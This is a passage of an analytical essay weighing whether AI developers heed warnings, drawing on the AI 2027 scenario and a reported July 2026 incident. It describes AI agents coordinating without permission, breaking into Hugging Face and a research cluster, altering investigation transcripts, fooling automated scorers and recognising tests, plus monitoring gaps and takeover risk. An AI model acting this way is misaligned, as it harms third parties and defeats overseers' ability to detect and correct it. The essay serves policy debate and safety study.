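The scenario gives no such numbers, but suppose the committee thinks losing to China would be half as bad as a takeover. If the lead is two months and an investigation takes three, $r$ is close to 1, so members should pause only if they think a takeover is more than 50% likely. If the lead is a year, $r$ might be 0.1, and a 5% chance would be enough. After seeing noisy probes and odd test results, a sceptic might put the risk at 20%, which would justify a pause with a one-year lead but not with a two-month lead.

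The people voting also have a personal stake. OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials would lose a lot of power by slowing down, so they have reason to exaggerate the downsides of a pause. The American public mostly supports negotiating with China but has no vote on the committee. AI 2027 doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable, since both endings start from the same lead and the same evidence. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment tip the vote.

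In 2019 Kokotajlo worried about a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world, whereas OpenBrain's leaders ignore warnings because their lead is small. A fast takeoff could produce both problems at once, because two months may be too short for people to investigate a suspicious AI but long enough for years' worth of research progress.

AI 2027 only partly supports this combination, because in both endings China stays strong enough that the United States needs a deal with it. In the race ending, humanity loses to AIs that have taken control of the leading projects on both sides, which is closer to Kokotajlo's original fear than to conquest by a country.

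### Objections and replies

A story about a race with China could encourage one. AI 2027 says it is an attempt to predict events, and the plot gives that claim some support, since China seeks arms control and the United States refuses. But in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can be careful because it has five times its rival's computing power. A reader could reasonably conclude that the United States should build the biggest lead it can and give up some of it for safety later.

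AI 2027 also assumes one clear leader. In its version of late 2026, OpenBrain pulls well ahead just as others seem to be catching up, whereas the real Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together on public tests that autumn. With several leaders, a company that paused would lose ground to American rivals as well as Chinese ones, and the government would have more companies to restrain. The AI Futures Project later wrote a scenario in which several AIs compete. Rival AIs might expose one another, but both endings of AI 2027 give reasons to doubt this. In the race ending, DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 suspects the Chinese AI, but the Chinese government won't believe the Americans.

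Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. States do have working defences in the scenario, where the two countries reach a stalemate in cyberwarfare after the slowdown vote. Ordinary people are far more passive. In the race ending, this is because the AIs already control the governments, armies and factories that might have protected them.

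That answer depends on people handing over control within about two years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect powerful AI to take decades to spread through society, which would give institutions much more time to respond. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think Congress and the courts would be too slow, divided or poorly informed to stop OpenBrain, and perhaps too deferential to the President. Their view is more convincing for a secret project that lasts a few months than for the years of open military and industrial expansion that follow.

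### How the forecast has held up

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule, but quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, a preliminary analysis of newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

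Their forecasts had moved both later and earlier. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. About three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

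In November, after studying Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On a combined benchmark the figure was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

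Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about what 80% of a doubling gives if calculated as $2^{0.8}$. They concluded that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. That figure depends on the conversion, because 1.7 describes all progress while the scenario's multipliers cover only algorithms. The scenario attributes about half of progress to algorithms, so a 1.7-fold overall speed-up corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of roughly 2.4 to 3.4. OpenBrain reaches that range between January and March 2027, so this rougher method puts reality two to four months ahead.

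A speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model. All the forecasters now expected an AI able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason, so their new forecast relies heavily on partly redacted evidence from one company. They wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. In 2019, Kokotajlo had started from Christiano's expectation of a soft takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano was now also calling for a pause and warning that AI might take over within six to twelve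 months.

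## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a test of whether warnings are heeded

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the agents, which were meant to work separately, began to coordinate without permission. About 1,200 of them found one another, and about 700 took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the alert that led to its investigation to 19 July. Staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Outside investigators published their findings on 26 August.

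OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The incident harmed another company, fell well short of catastrophe, and happened while OpenAI's closest rivals were only slightly behind or ahead. AI 2027 depicts developers continuing their work in such a position.

### What companies and the government did next

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who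 had talked to many signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later.

OpenAI helped shape the wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Around the same time, he was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. That model had taken part in the intrusion, though an unreleased research model did most of it. Selling a finished model is compatible with training the next one more slowly, although the sales also fund the next one.

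OpenAI did slow down for a while. It stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one at a time under tighter controls. For the latest models meant for release, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

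Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The intrusion was one reason for the pause. OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model not involved in the intrusion, might have hacking abilities at the level OpenAI's policy labelled "Critical", at which the company had committed to pausing development. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

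Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers events up to 13 July. It does not cover the following six days, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. Platformer notes in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that they could not rule out that one of the models they used had misled them.

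The following week, on 31 August, Anthropic published a review of its own safety practices, in which it called for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible", and the next day it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. Google then released four models in seven weeks, and by late November Anthropic and OpenAI had both replaced their September models with stronger ones.

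On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. Reuters reported that month, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that.

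Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, published by The Next Web in November 2026, reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score.

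### Kokotajlo's testimony

In September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley began investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Kokotajlo testified before it on 30 September. He told the senators that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to pace the frontier, but that they "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said they would then have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one in July, and people would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on.

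He expects the next warning to be harder to see, for three reasons. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Developers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Models are also rapidly becoming superhuman hackers, so a misaligned one might destroy or fake the evidence against it.

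The July incident supports these reasons unevenly. It most supports the worry about faked evidence, since agents had altered portions of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined (Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*). On testing, Kokotajlo pointed out that the models had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. But the written reasoning was still very informative. OpenAI had no monitor reading it during those tests, but when it later ran its current monitors over the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That the reasoning was informative in July doesn't refute Kokotajlo's claim, which is about where the trend is going.

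One of the two measures Kokotajlo recommended was much more transparency. He said that several groups of agents had gone rogue and that METR was allowed to investigate only one of the incidents. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

The other was to move computing power away from the automation of AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. The rest could go to safety research and useful products, and would lower prices. This would be a fivefold cut at first, but a cap set as a share of computing power allows more research as companies build more data centres. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a 10% share would match the amount it uses for research today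 after about 2.3 years.

Kokotajlo also gave the senators a way to check whether companies are sincere about pacing. If they really slow down, the trends towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI "will bend downwards". The evidence so far suggests the opposite, since METR concluded in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up. But METR was assessing the situation in October, too early to reflect anything the companies proposed at the end of November. A company could also hold back and still show a rising trend, if progress would otherwise have sped up even more. And because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, outsiders can't apply the test properly without the transparency that Kokotajlo asked for.

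Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had already published an alternative to a race in *AI 2040* on 9 July. They describe the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland has since explained that they think a deal is necessary because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A reader of Plan A objected that it seems to assume American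 leaders will believe in a race to superintelligence by 2028 and build their China policy around it, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues.

### Whether to pause now or wait

The investigation alarmed Cotra more than she had expected. She wrote that, compared with the cheating by AI models that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not the probability of a takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A takeover could follow later, as the company handed over more of its work to AI.

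Cotra isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late. The July agents focused on fooling an automated scorer and left a record that people could still interpret. Later agents might focus on fooling people, and companies might patch over the problems they find. Less dramatic warnings are common. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model in a recent study tried to cheat at least sometimes.

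Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, a company might want to stop because it sees its AI going wrong, but China might steal the system and continue.

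The calculation for OpenBrain's committee shows why security matters so much to him. If China can steal the model, the chance that it takes the lead during a pause stays high no matter how far ahead the leader is, and even a frightening warning may not justify stopping. Better security lowers that chance. Christiano's pause would therefore make it easier for companies to act on the next warning, even if they learned nothing new about alignment from it.

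Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. He disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about whether better AI can speed up AI research by a huge factor without more computing power or new real-world data. If it can, better AIs would find more efficient methods, which would produce still better AIs, and this loop might deliver ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50% (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

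If Erdil is right about the timing, a pause now would probably come years before the most dangerous period. Patel's subtitle for the discussion, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", suggests another reason to wait. People may not support a pause for long if they don't know what it is for. But waiting for better understanding makes sense only if clearer warnings will arrive in time, which Cotra doubts. Even 10–20% is a high chance of something this dangerous. The two debaters agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

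### Noticing, understanding and acting

Developers can fail to heed a warning because they miss it, misjudge it, or understand it and carry on anyway. AI 2027 is mainly about the last kind of failure, since OpenBrain's committee votes after hearing the case against Agent-4.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. When security staff opened an incident on 5 July, those in charge did not know what the other team had seen in May. They made repairs, and the tests resumed. At least by OpenAI's own account, nobody who knew about all of these events had to choose between safety and staying ahead of a rival.

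Weak monitoring and poor communication explain this better than competition does, though competition may have played a background role. OpenAI had reserved its monitors mostly for the work it considered riskiest, and it now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. A company in a close race has a reason to avoid that expense, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI left these tests unmonitored for that reason.

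By August OpenAI understood the incident much better, though people still disagreed about what it meant. One reading is that the problem lay mostly in the test set-up. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, and in later tests those safeguards cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Newer models may also behave better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trap built from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July intrusion, went for forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

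Kokotajlo suspects that the industry tends to apply "duct tape" and believe the problem is solved. Astra's result is good news if the model behaves the same way outside tests, but it is the kind of evidence he expects to become worthless. In AI 2027, too, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear while Agent-4 stays misaligned. The result alone doesn't show whether Astra's problem has been fixed or only hidden. Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Less than two weeks later Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that "No lab has a robust solution". People at the same company drew different lessons, which looks more like honest disagreement than a choice to ignore the danger.

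OpenAI's pause counts against the simplest version of the claim in AI 2027, because the company stopped important work while its rivals were close. OpenAI also made lasting changes. Its monitors now cover all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after publishing its report on the incident, and the other leading companies did not join the pause.

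Competition is a better explanation for that. The employees who signed the July statement wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, and it justified the change by describing what happens when one developer stops (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 30 November Amodei repeated that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build it first. He also pointed to the benefits of AI and said he believed companies could build it safely, so fear of rivals was only part of his case.

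Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one, and committed Anthropic to trying 14 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. The longer wait would delay it by about two months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would delay it by only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from a group that wants a much larger slowdown.

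If competition stops these companies from slowing down, they should welcome a rule that binds all of them. The Accord doesn't test this, because it is voluntary and its first deadlines concern auditors and safety teams, not speed. Fear of China is a weaker reason to refuse a short delay than a long one. In early December the best Chinese open-weight model trailed by 93 days, which is longer than a two-month delay. Most of the pressure on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also comes from one another, and American law could change that without China's consent.
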